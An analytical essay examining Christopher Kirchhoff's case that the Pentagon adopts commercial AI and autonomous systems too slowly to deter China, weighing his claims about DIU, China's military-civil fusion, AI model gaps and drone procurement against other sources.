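# Christopher Kirchhoff on US–China military technology competition and AI

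## Who Kirchhoff is and what he argues

Christopher Kirchhoff is an American political scientist and former national security official who helped found the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the office the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy commercial technology for military use. He and Raj Shah, a former fighter pilot and software entrepreneur, took over the office in 2016 and later wrote its history, *Unit X* (2024). In the book and in related essays and interviews, Kirchhoff argues that the United States is adopting new military technology too slowly to stay ahead of China.

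The argument has four premises and a conclusion. The numbering below is not his, but every part appears either in Kirchhoff (2023), *A Requiem for Defense Innovation?*, or in a podcast interview with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Goldsmith, Kirchhoff and Patja (2024), *Christopher Kirchhoff on How the Pentagon and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the…*

1. The leading technology now comes from commercial companies and no longer from defence laboratories.
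2. China has a state strategy, military-civil fusion, for making civilian technology available to its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army.
3. Cheap autonomous systems can defeat expensive platforms such as tanks and aircraft carriers.
4. The Pentagon has enough new technology within reach but fails to put it into wide use. Kirchhoff, borrowing from the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, calls this an "innovation adoption problem".

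Kirchhoff concludes that to deter war, the US must quickly move money from established, expensive weapons to commercial AI and autonomous systems.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing adversaries that it would fail or do them more harm than good. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, unlike a drone that a pilot steers remotely. Kirchhoff does not always distinguish between the two. He repeatedly cites Ukraine's withdrawal of its 31 American Abrams tanks from the front after Russian kamikaze drones had knocked out about a quarter of them, but he does not say to what extent those drones steered themselves.

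If commercial companies lead in technology and the Pentagon is slow to adopt it, that shows only that American forces have worse technology than they could. Kirchhoff uses China's strategy to argue that this shortfall matters relative to a rival, and the tanks in Ukraine to argue that it would matter in battle. For new systems to deter China, its leaders would also have to notice them, believe that they work, and think an attack less promising because of them. Kirchhoff seems aware of this. In the December 2025 Axios interview *Chris Kirchhoff*, he said the "real question" was when autonomous systems would provide a layer of deterrence that the US does not have today.

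Parts of the argument are now close to official policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described the acquisition of new weapons technology as "unacceptably slow", according to the Brennan Center. In October 2026 he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set deadlines for working out the details, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Even with agreement at the top, the Pentagon still faces eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation it wants, according to a case study of autonomous drones in Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026).

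### Career and commercial interests

Kirchhoff came to the Pentagon in 2009 with a doctorate in politics from Cambridge and an interest in the sociology of technology. He became an aide to General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, and organised a trip to Silicon Valley for him. In a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *The Pentagon's Innovation Insurgents*, he recalls that Dempsey took an unplanned ride in Google's self-driving car and asked what the hardware cost, and the engineers said about $3,000. Kirchhoff says this was when Dempsey saw that consumer electronics would change warfare too.

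He then became director for strategic planning on President Obama's National Security Council, and moved from there to DIU. The Aspen Ideas Festival's biography from that time, *Christopher Kirchhoff*, lists him as one of four partners overseeing the office. He left in 2017.

Kirchhoff said in Conversations with Tyler's *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War* (2024) that he "got a chance to serve on" the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. His role was smaller than that wording suggests. He was not a commissioner, and NSCAI's *Staff List* names both him and Shah among the outside contributors.

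In 2024 Kirchhoff finished a policy residency at the AI developer Anthropic, where he worked on national security questions, some with safety researchers on its Frontier Red Team. He then joined Scale AI, which prepares data for AI models and builds applications with them. He was its head of applied AI strategy and global security in December 2025. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in 2025, Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta, and a new chief executive arrived in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

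Scale sells AI to the Pentagon. Its best-known military product is Thunderforge, a planning and command system for the American military headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe. According to The Washington Times, Scale is building it with Anduril and Microsoft under a DIU programme, so Kirchhoff's employer supplies the office he helped to found. When he joined the company, Kirchhoff called Thunderforge "the most important project in national security today". Shah is managing partner of Shield Capital, a venture fund that invests in technology with both commercial and military uses.

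None of this makes his premises false. Kirchhoff published the long version of his case in 2023, before he joined Scale, and its starting point is more than twenty years old. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military policy, criticized a New York Times essay by Shah and Kirchhoff in *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial*. He drew attention to Shah's fund and warned that the potential profits from moving fast cloud the decision about whether to do so. Yet he agreed with them that the Pentagon's procurement practices are "woefully out of date".

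The interests matter more when readers have to rely on Kirchhoff's own account. He chooses the examples and evaluates an office he helped create. When Axios asked him which national security trend deserved more attention, he named the share of the Pentagon's budget that goes to venture-backed defence companies and urged the Pentagon to raise it faster. Shah's fund stands to gain directly from that advice. Readers can judge Kirchhoff's reasoning on its merits, but they may still want a second source for his claims about Thunderforge and about how much DIU achieved.

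### Why commercial technology comes first

The first premise comes from Ash Carter, who was defence secretary from 2015 to 2017. In 2001 Carter, then a Harvard professor, published "Keeping the Technological Edge" with Marcel Lettre and Shane Smith. They wrote that the Pentagon had once largely created advanced technology itself, but that such technology was becoming commercial and global, and most future military innovations would derive from products that companies had developed for commercial reasons. An army cannot then stay ahead by invention alone, because its rivals can buy the same products. The lead goes to whoever puts them to military use first. The American military therefore had to become "the world's fastest adapter and adopter of commercial technology". Kirchhoff sums this up by saying that the Pentagon must be a "fast follower".

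He supports the thesis with spending figures. Federal research spending dropped at the end of the Cold War and then stayed roughly flat, while business spending climbed steeply. A 2016 DIU chart, using data from 1953 to 2013, shows the private sector outspending the federal government by more than three to one. Kirchhoff often adds that by 2016 each of the five big technology companies had a higher market value than the whole US defence industry, and that Apple had enough cash to buy every major defence contractor.

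The stock market comparison proves little, since share prices reflect expected profit and an advertising business can be enormously profitable. The research totals are better evidence, although they cover every industry and don't show how much of the money goes into anything an army could use. Kirchhoff's 2023 chapter gives a narrower, more relevant count. Heidi Shyu, then the Pentagon's research chief, had identified 14 critical technology areas, and the commercial sector led in 11 of them.

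Kirchhoff sees limits to what the commercial market can supply. He told Goldsmith and colleagues that perhaps four companies in the world can build a stealth fighter, and he accepts that the Pentagon funded the basic research behind many of the commercial advances he admires. His premise about commercial technology is strongest for AI, which he thinks has developed entirely outside the defence industry.

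### How DIU buys

Carter announced the office at Stanford University in April 2015. It was first called DIUx, with the x for "experimental", and Kirchhoff had run the working group that produced the concept. The first version struggled, partly because it couldn't sign contracts quickly. Carter relaunched it in 2016 under Kirchhoff, Shah and two other partners, and had it report directly to him. He also gave the office the unusual right to request a waiver from any internal policy that blocked its work. The official who owned the policy had 14 days to answer, and any refusal went straight to Carter. His successor, James Mattis, made the office permanent, and it dropped the x in 2018.

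DIU's budget in its first full year was $30 million, too little for its own purchases to change what the Pentagon buys, but it could hope to develop a purchasing method that larger offices would copy.

Federal contracting was too slow for start-ups. Under the ordinary acquisition rules, a contract takes 18 to 24 months. A start-up typically has to raise new money about every 18 months, as Shah explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Silicon Valley and the Future of Warfare*, so it may run out of funds before the government signs. It also has to set up separate accounts to satisfy the Pentagon's auditors. Even if it delivers a working prototype, it can still lose the much more lucrative production contract to a larger rival that knows the system better. Investors therefore told their start-ups to avoid Pentagon contracts.

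DIU's workaround started with other transaction authority (OTA), which frees an agency from many of the ordinary contracting rules. OTA dates from 1958, when NASA needed to contract quickly with small suppliers. But a firm that had proved its product in an OTA pilot had no clear path to selling it in volume. In 2016 Lauren Dailey, a 29-year-old acquisition specialist at DIU, found a sentence in section 815 of the new National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, that let the Pentagon convert a successful OTA pilot directly into a production contract. She wrote a 20-page paper on how to use it and flew to Washington with Kirchhoff. He told ChinaTalk that in just over two weeks the Pentagon's lawyers and acquisition officials had agreed to a new procedure, the Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO).

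DIU holds a contest for a product that meets a military need, then signs an OTA contract with the winner for a pilot, in which the military tries the product out. If the pilot succeeds, any part of the Pentagon can order the product in quantity without a new competition or renegotiation. Kirchhoff gives the example of a company that proves a single drone and sells the army 10,000 the next day. In his interview with Goldsmith and colleagues, he says the first contract takes 10 to 14 days. In his 2023 chapter he says under a month, and Shah says 60 days. Even 60 days is about a ninth of the 18 months a start-up could otherwise expect to wait.

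The main example is an app for scheduling aerial refuelling. During the air war against the Islamic State (ISIS), American planners had to arrange 1,500 tanker refuellings a day. DIU took 132 days and spent $1.5 million to deliver software to optimise the schedule. According to Kirchhoff, a conventional programme had failed to do the same in ten years and for $750 million.

Those ratios describe one planning tool. The air force was impressed enough to create its own software unit, Kessel Run, and to put the app's project manager in charge. Kessel Run had grown to about 1,200 people by the time it finished overhauling the entire command-and-control system of the same operations centre in Qatar, about five years after the app. So the app is good evidence that the ordinary process can waste years on a problem that a small team could solve in months, but much weaker evidence that small, fast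 contracts can replace large programmes altogether.

A successful pilot does not guarantee sales either, as REAN Cloud discovered in 2018. In a pilot, the company had shown that it could move old software to the cloud for US Transportation Command, which runs military transport. It won a production contract with a ceiling of $950 million, DIU's largest award until then. Two weeks later Oracle, the existing supplier, protested to the Government Accountability Office, the federal spending watchdog, although it had never entered the competition. Within days, before any ruling, the Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million and restricted the contract to Transportation Command. Section 815 had removed a legal obstacle, but competitors could still protest and the Pentagon could still change its mind. Kirchhoff writes that the reasons for the cut remain in dispute and that companies in Silicon Valley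 still cite the episode as grounds for avoiding the Pentagon.

### The billions credited to the method

Kirchhoff usually measures the CSO's success in dollars, but his figures mix DIU's own contracts with totals for the whole department. DIU signed contracts worth $892.7 million between June 2016 and the end of 2021, or roughly $160 million a year. He puts the department's total at $39 billion by 2022 in his chapter and at $70 billion in his 2024 interviews. The Warsaw Security Forum's 2025 biography, *Christopher Kirchhoff*, gives $80 billion. DIU's own contracts come to a little over 2 per cent of the $39 billion.

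DIU's share of the credit for the larger sums is also uncertain. Kirchhoff's source for the $39 billion is a magazine article about OTA contracts in general, and OTAs existed for decades before DIU. Other offices may have signed some of those contracts without relying on Dailey's discovery. Kirchhoff told Goldsmith and colleagues that the $70 billion went mostly to firms that had never worked with the department, but gave no breakdown. Shah was more careful, saying that the purchases had come through many organisations. The introduction to Conversations with Tyler goes furthest, describing Kirchhoff himself as "responsible for $70 billion in technology acquisition".

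It is also unclear how much private investment DIU caused. By Kirchhoff's count, companies with DIU funding had raised $11.7 billion from venture capitalists, about $20 for every dollar of DIU's prototype contracts, and he takes this as a sign that the office was seeding a new industry. DIU probably attracted some of this money, because a first government customer reassures investors, but it also picked companies that investors already liked. One of the successes he describes to Goldsmith and colleagues is Joby Aviation, which makes electric aircraft that take off vertically. Joby had plenty of capital but wanted access to a military test range.

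## China's military-civil fusion and how far it threatens the US

Kirchhoff argues that American slowness is dangerous because military-civil fusion is opening China's commercial technology to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He wrote in 2023 that the Pentagon would not win a future war unless it embraced commercial technology at least as much as its adversaries did, and he called fusion "a pacing threat of its own".

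McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), trace the idea to 1978. That year, Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, mainly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it a pillar of his defence policy. Xi wants the civilian and defence sectors to form an "integrated national strategic system", in which the PLA could draw on technology from the whole economy and civilian firms would compete with the state arms makers for its contracts. The reforms meant to create that competition have had mixed success. Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less in public, for unclear reasons, but their goals for the defence sector have stayed the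 same.

### What the policy demands and what companies do

Kirchhoff's dates are a little different. In 2023 he wrote that Xi announced fusion "almost in parallel" with Carter's initiatives of 2015. A year later he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Xi had announced it before DIU existed. Both could be true if Xi spoke early in 2015, but Hu had introduced the strategy in 2007, and Deng's version dated from 1978. China had therefore been working on the problem for decades before DIU was created, without solving it.

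Kirchhoff told Conversations with Tyler that Xi had "essentially directed any technology company in China" to make its technology available to the PLA. In public records, the PLA's AI purchasing looks more like an ordinary market. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. At least 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts, and 1,560 won at least one. They think firms bid even for small contracts because a successful job can lead to unadvertised work with better margins, and because registered military suppliers get subsidies and prestige. The notices show that the PLA buys a good deal of civilian technology, but they don't rule out compulsion, since a private order to hand over software would never appear in a contract notice.

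Kirchhoff said that a Chinese start-up with a useful product "might suddenly find a PLA officer being added" to its board, but he named no company and did not say how often this happens. The contract study can't be used to check his claim, because McFaul and colleagues recorded each supplier's founding date, headquarters, capital and parent organisation, but not its directors. They accept that many apparently private firms almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

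The same study's detailed analysis covers the 338 organisations that won at least two PLA contracts. Nearly three-quarters of them were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership, and two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. But the state-owned enterprises won more money, $242.9 million against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors, and their average contract was more than four times as large. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

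In China, as at the Pentagon, new companies win plenty of small contracts while the established arms makers keep the big ones. Kirchhoff tends to portray China as able to simply order its companies to cooperate, while procurement rules slow the US. Semafor's *China wins with US playbook* goes further and claims that China has "mastered" the American model of turning commercial technology into military power. The contracts suggest that China is making progress but that its own prime contractors remain an obstacle. McFaul and colleagues do not know whether fusion caused the newcomers' success. Their sample is also small and covers only unclassified contracts. Those with a published price total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year.

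### The "double challenge"

Kirchhoff explained the danger most fully in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, where he called it a "double challenge". In the 1991 Gulf War, the US showed that it could put bombs "down chimneys". Chinese and Russian analysts studied the combination of sensors, communications and guided weapons that made this possible. Their countries then set out to build their own versions and to develop weapons to disrupt the American one. China is now adding commercial technology to that effort through military-civil fusion.

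Most of Kirchhoff's evidence is about weapons built to defeat American forces, with little about commercial technology. His main example is China's test of a nuclear-capable hypersonic weapon on 27 July 2021. When a satellite detects the launch of an ordinary ballistic missile, defenders can calculate from its arc where it will land, but a hypersonic weapon can steer on the way. In his 2023 chapter, Kirchhoff wrote that the Chinese weapon flew at ten times the speed of sound and could evade all known defences. He also wrote that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had called the test China's "Sputnik moment", but according to the headline in his endnote, the chairman called it "very close to" one.

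By July 2024 Kirchhoff was more cautious about hypersonic weapons. He told Conversations with Tyler that they were "incredibly hard to produce" and tended to destroy themselves in flight. China had tested what looked like an almost operational weapon, but in his view the balance of power would change only when some country could make 25 to 100 of them, rather than the five or seven it test-fired each year. He still expected these weapons to shift that balance more than anything else over the next five years. He listed heat-resistant titanium, better guidance and manufacturing at scale as the obstacles. Military-civil fusion may help with some of these, but he doesn't say how.

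The link to commercial technology is much clearer for "carrier-killers", ballistic missiles designed to hit ships hundreds or thousands of miles away. Kirchhoff thinks they have ended the era of the aircraft carrier. As Trevithick (2026) points out in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, hitting a ship at that range requires finding it, tracking it as it moves and sending corrections to the missile in flight. That takes a "kill web", a network connecting satellites, aircraft and ships to the weapons. The network produces more data than human operators can handle, but AI can sort through it and flag likely targets.

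Civilian researchers do seem to be helping here. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public AI-related defence contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for a maritime kill web, according to a press report excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. It is not one of the "Seven Sons" universities that work most closely with the arms industry. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said in December 2026 that over the past year the PLA had been integrating AI into such a network "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". He gave no figures. Still, the threat to carriers is the best case for Kirchhoff's double challenge, because the missile's effectiveness depends on the software that finds the ship.

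His other two pieces of evidence are thin. He mentions only in passing that China is working on quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make extremely sensitive measurements. He also writes that by 2022 fusion was bearing fruit "of the kind that kept making US forces lose in war games", but he doesn't identify the games or cite a source. The result of a war game depends heavily on its scenario and on what the designers assume about each side's weapons, so without those details readers can't tell whether commercial technology contributed to the defeats.

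Kirchhoff also says little about the war he wants to deter. One section of his 2023 chapter is titled "Today in Ukraine, Tomorrow in Taiwan", but Taiwan does not appear in the section's text. The section covers the Pentagon's budget, a cyberattack on an American pipeline, the hypersonic test, and drones in Armenia and Ukraine. It also contains his harshest verdict on the Pentagon's plans, that they are a recipe for defeat by China. He does not discuss how China might invade or blockade Taiwan, or which lessons from a land war would apply to a fight across a sea. In the December 2025 interview with Axios, he described the future of defence as "a race to adopt commercial technology" without mentioning China.

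### How large the American lead in AI is

In 2024 Kirchhoff told Conversations with Tyler that the US seemed to have a "breakout advantage" in generative AI. He credited freer markets and the lack of anything like Xi's suppression of the technology industry. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, thought China's leaders feared AI too much for the country ever to catch up. Kirchhoff agreed about public chatbots, which censors had delayed to make sure 60,000 forbidden topics would not come up. But he said large Chinese institutions were working on military AI without those constraints.

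Cowen objected that many advances with military uses come out of general research by accident, so a country that freed only its military research would fall behind in AI as a whole. Kirchhoff replied that the US has a similar problem, since the iPhone and the F-35 fighter come from separate industries. He came close to conceding the point, because he believes this separation has left American weapons with outdated electronics. His reply is also hard to reconcile with his account of fusion, because the PLA gains little from fusion if China's military AI advances in institutions cut off from its censored commercial sector.

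An easier route for the PLA is to adapt finished commercial models. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found evidence that it is already using Chinese language models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026, while the best American downloadable model was about six months behind. Raschka used benchmark scores, which don't measure military usefulness, and companies may have stronger unreleased models. Even so, the gap between released models is no longer large enough to be called a "breakout advantage".

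China trails the US in computing power for AI. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less efficient. The chip shortage would matter in a war as well as in training AI, because an army that wanted AI to analyse intelligence and draft plans all day would need many chips to run it.

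Chinese military researchers use distillation to reduce the computing power they need. In this technique, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the computing. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers linked to the PLA use distillation widely, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic among their sources. Researchers in one PLA cyber-warfare unit, for example, wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

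GPT-3.5 was several years old by then, and a published paper does not prove that the PLA fielded the result. China rejects the American accusations of improper distillation, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, denies that it built its K3 model this way. Still, distillation exposes a weakness in any strategy based on commercial AI. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems when they can extract the logic of the public models underneath. The Pentagon's advantage will therefore become less exclusive as it relies more on models that anyone can query.

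Kirchhoff told the Council on Foreign Relations that because the microelectronics market is global, American margins "are always going to be thin" and any advantage will be temporary. In his 2023 chapter, he reports that 82 per cent of the technology in the Iranian-built kamikaze drones Russia fired at Kyiv was American. Iran has no technology sector comparable to China's, so rivals can get commercial technology without a fusion strategy. Kirchhoff sees this as a reason to worry less about who invents something and more about who gets it into service first.

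### Whether the PLA fields AI faster

If China's best models are three months behind America's, the Pentagon loses that lead if it takes three months longer than the PLA to put a new model to use. There is far less evidence about how quickly the two militaries adopt models than about how good the models are.

The best source on the PLA's side is the study by Probasco and colleagues, who collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents, then reviewed a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They noticed an emphasis on countering American strengths, including many requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines or to counteract satellites. The PLA also wants AI to support its officers' decisions, partly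 because it does not fully trust their judgment. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once, at distances of more than 200 miles.

Many of the requests have small budgets and require delivery within three to six months of signing, about as fast as DIU delivered its refuelling app. This suggests that the PLA also wants to try many things cheaply and see what works. Unlike DIU, the PLA often shuts out start-ups, because many requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. The authors can't say whether the PLA adopted anything these projects produced. They also left out most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which Kirchhoff thinks will decide the next war.

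Chinese experts have been less confident about military AI than their government. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, used dozens of Chinese-language journal articles to describe what the country's defence specialists saw as the technological obstacles to AI-enabled warfare. In Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University said the open Chinese literature was still "frank that China cannot currently close the overall gap" in military AI.

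China may have surpassed the US in AI for drone swarms, one Taiwan-based analyst told Defense News. In a January 2026 test broadcast on Chinese state television, a single soldier supervised about 200 drones. The test doesn't show how the swarm would cope with jamming or enemy fire, so it establishes at most that China takes the technology seriously. China's military parade in September 2025 also highlighted unmanned vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

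The American record is better for software than for drones. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini in its department-wide AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Two years earlier, Kirchhoff had complained to ChinaTalk that the department was building its own chatbot interface when it could have bought one off the shelf. During the 2026 war with Iran, technical experts working alongside staff at US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Drones have arrived much more slowly. By mid-2026, suppliers had delivered fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under the Pentagon's drone initiative, according to a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Ukraine, by comparison, built about 4 million drones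 and robotic systems in a year.

The American lead in models and chips probably matters most in planning, intelligence and cyber operations, where the military can use better AI as soon as it reaches a secure network. It matters less for drones, which also depend on factories. Another US advantage is recent experience of using AI in combat, which the PLA can't buy. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Defense News that AI played a key role in identifying targets and planning missions against Iran. He expects the PLA to learn from that war, much as Kirchhoff says it learned from the 1991 Gulf War.

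## Why he says the Pentagon adopts technology too slowly

Kirchhoff sees two separate American production systems, one for the military and one for consumers, which the cover of *Unit X* represents with an F-35 fighter and an iPhone. He thinks the Pentagon falls behind because it buys nearly everything from the military system.

### The F-35 and the iPhone

Before ordering a major weapon, the Pentagon draws up requirements, a list of what military planners think the weapon must do, and the contractor designs to that list. Kirchhoff told Goldsmith and colleagues that the F-35's design froze in 2001, when Lockheed Martin won the contract, and that the jet became fully operational only in 2016. Its electronics aged in the meantime, whereas the iPhone gets a new processor every year. In 2024 he told ChinaTalk that the F-35 still ran on PowerPC processors, a type of chip that Apple had dropped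 from its computers by 2006.

Kirchhoff thinks the military procurement system developed for understandable reasons. Few companies can build a stealth fighter and there is one dominant customer, so competition does little to hold down the price. The Pentagon therefore has its own accounting rules and, he estimates, at least 3,500 auditors to enforce them. The rules protect taxpayers, but they also cause delays and deter companies that can sell to a $25 trillion consumer market instead. He compares the prime contractors to electric utilities because they have worked this way for so long.

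Comparing the F-35 to a phone is a little unfair, because a phone maker doesn't have to design a stealth airframe or prove that a new chip will release a missile safely. Putting newer computers into a fighter is also hard. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for a year from July 2023 because the software for the upgraded computers wasn't ready.

Kirchhoff also gets the price wrong when he calls the F-35 "a 700 million dollar fighter". The Pentagon pays roughly $80 million to $110 million for each one, depending on the version. He may have been thinking of the B-21 bomber, whose unit cost he gives as $692 million in his 2023 chapter. Or he may have meant the jet's lifetime cost, which is an estimated $1.7 trillion for about 2,500 aircraft, or nearly $700 million each.

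Kirchhoff argues for commercial AI because it improves quickly, whether or not it is cheaper. He told Conversations with Tyler that if 2027 AI is going to beat 2026 AI on the battlefield, the military had better get its AI from the commercial system. A force that freezes its design for 15 years would go to war with AI many generations old, while one that buys commercially could be a year behind at most.

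That last step holds only if the armed forces can install each new model soon after its release. They have to move it onto classified networks, test it again and learn what mistakes it makes. If this takes 18 months and a better model comes out every six months, the military will always be using an old one, whoever built it. Buying commercially is probably necessary but not sufficient for keeping up.

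### Inventing and adopting

As a young Pentagon aide, Kirchhoff was a liaison to DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, and learned about all its programmes. He thought DARPA was right about the future battlefield far more often than wrong, yet the army, navy and air force adopted very few of its ideas. If he is right, more research funding would mostly lead to more unused prototypes.

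In an example he gave ChinaTalk, the navy can easily buy another aircraft carrier because it knows the suppliers and the schedule for getting one through Congress. But an officer who wants 1,000 drones to experiment with may find that no office is responsible for them and no category of funding fits.

His fullest example of a blocked adoption is Capella Space. Its founder, the former NASA engineer Payam Banazadeh, had found a way to fit synthetic aperture radar into a very small satellite. This radar can take images through cloud and darkness, but it needs so much power that governments had been almost the only ones to fly it. DIU wanted it for watching North Korea, which was starting to build so many long-range missiles that American interceptors might not stop them all. The US would then have to find and destroy missiles on the ground. DIU concluded that a few Capella satellites could largely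 close the gap in surveillance.

The defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs directed that DIU receive $50 million for the deal, but the money never arrived. Kirchhoff says officials held Capella back mainly because they worried that a cheap alternative would weaken support for another contractor's spy satellite programme, which was years late, billions of dollars over budget and up for reapproval in Congress.

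In the interview he didn't name the rival programme, so listeners can't tell whether officials were protecting a bad purchase or a more capable satellite. Capella had not yet put anything into orbit. He is more positive about the episode in his 2023 chapter, where he lists finding a low-cost way to provide this radar among DIU's "initial wins" and says DIU prompted the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz to lead an investment in Capella. The company later supplied images to Ukraine's military. So the technology survived on private money, and the Pentagon mainly lost time.

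Days after Carter relaunched DIU, two congressional staff members cut its next budget to zero. According to Kirchhoff, one wanted more of the money to go to Indiana, and the other was angry that Carter had refused him an air force plane for a trip abroad. Congress later restored the money.

When Cowen asked whether laws or culture stopped the military from adopting drones faster, Kirchhoff answered that it was "completely cultural inertia". His own stories don't quite fit that answer. In most of them, somebody controls a budget line and has a reason to defend it, and a more adventurous culture at the Pentagon wouldn't remove those reasons.

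### The budget argument

Kirchhoff's main evidence that the Pentagon isn't serious is its spending. At its peak before 2023, DIU spent 0.01 per cent of the defence budget and less than 0.05 per cent of the procurement budget. He also cites a McKinsey estimate that early-stage technology received $34 billion of the $857 billion for national security in 2022, about 4 per cent, with no increase planned for the next five years. He wrote that continuing these trends with slightly more new technology was a "strategy for losing a future war with China".

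The shares have risen since. Congress gave DIU just under $1 billion for 2024, only about 0.1 per cent of defence spending. Replicator, the Pentagon's 2023 initiative to field large numbers of autonomous systems quickly, was by Kirchhoff's account getting less than 1 per cent of procurement money in 2024. The Pentagon had announced it outside the normal budget cycle and had to take the money from other programmes.

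A small share doesn't prove that the Pentagon is spending too little. DIU's refuelling app cost very little, and if commercial technology is that cheap, an army could adopt a lot of it without changing its budget much. The percentages are better evidence of underspending on drones and satellites, which the military has to buy in quantity.

Kirchhoff wants to pay for the new systems by buying fewer old ones. He told Cowen that tanks "are not a great investment" and that the navy shouldn't buy more aircraft carriers. He admires the Marine Corps, which gave up its tanks and three infantry battalions to prepare for war in the western Pacific, despite protests from retired generals. He accepts that the US needs some very expensive weapons, but asks what else a fraction of the money could do. He calculates that for the price of one carrier, the navy could buy 21,702,838 Starlink satellite internet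 terminals. That figure is correct if a carrier costs $13 billion and a terminal $599. But nobody needs that many terminals, and they can't launch aircraft, so the comparison is little help in deciding whether to build the carrier.

The air force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, are closer to what he has in mind. He described the programme as a purchase of 10,000 supersonic stealth drones, but the air force was planning for about 1,000, and the first two models fly below the speed of sound. He also called both finalists, Anduril and General Atomics, nontraditional contractors, although General Atomics had been selling Predator drones to the Pentagon since the 1990s.

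The Kirchhoff chapter of 2023 ends with a list of recommendations:

- DIU should report directly to the defence secretary again, under a director with standing in the technology industry, and help develop new ways of fighting as well as buying products.
- Its budget should rise to $1 billion a year for a three-year trial, and stay there if the results justify it.
- The Pentagon should judge DIU by whether it changes war plans, especially for the Indo-Pacific, and what the whole department buys, and no longer by the number and size of its contracts.
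- The deputy secretary should write a strategy for adopting commercial technology across the armed services, and the department should hire technologists into its top offices.
- Congress should let the Pentagon move more money between programmes without asking, provide flexible funding that lasts several years, and accept the loss of some defence jobs in members' own districts.

Congress acted quickly on the first two. By mid-2024 the law required DIU's director to report to the secretary, the budget was almost exactly what Kirchhoff had asked for, and a former Apple executive, Doug Beck, was in charge. The third is the most useful, because contract totals don't show whether anyone used the product in the field. Kirchhoff himself didn't stick to it in his 2024 interviews, where he still presented the $70 billion in purchases as DIU's great success.

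### What Ukraine and the Middle East show

Kirchhoff cites recent wars as evidence that the old weapons are failing. When he and Shah visited the Ukrainian front in October 2023, most of the drones they found were Ukrainian. Nearly 300 local companies were building them, and small workshops could rewrite a drone's software overnight when the Russians changed their jamming. Ukrainian start-ups had also used open-source software to combine drone video and sensor data for coordinated attacks. He thinks they had in effect copied the US Air Force's battle management system for a tiny fraction of the cost.

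His Middle Eastern examples are from 2023 and 2024. Hamas used small quadcopters to knock out the generators that powered Israel's surveillance towers on the Gaza border. Hezbollah's rockets, cruise missiles and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, drove 85,000 Israelis from their homes in the north. The Houthis used a similar mix of weapons, including sea drones, to attack ships in the Red Sea, which carries 12 per cent of global shipping.

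These cases show that cheap weapons can seriously damage an advanced military, but they are weaker evidence that expensive weapons are obsolete. Hezbollah and the Houthis also used missiles. Four months after Kirchhoff's interviews, Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire following an Israeli campaign that relied heavily on crewed aircraft and good intelligence.

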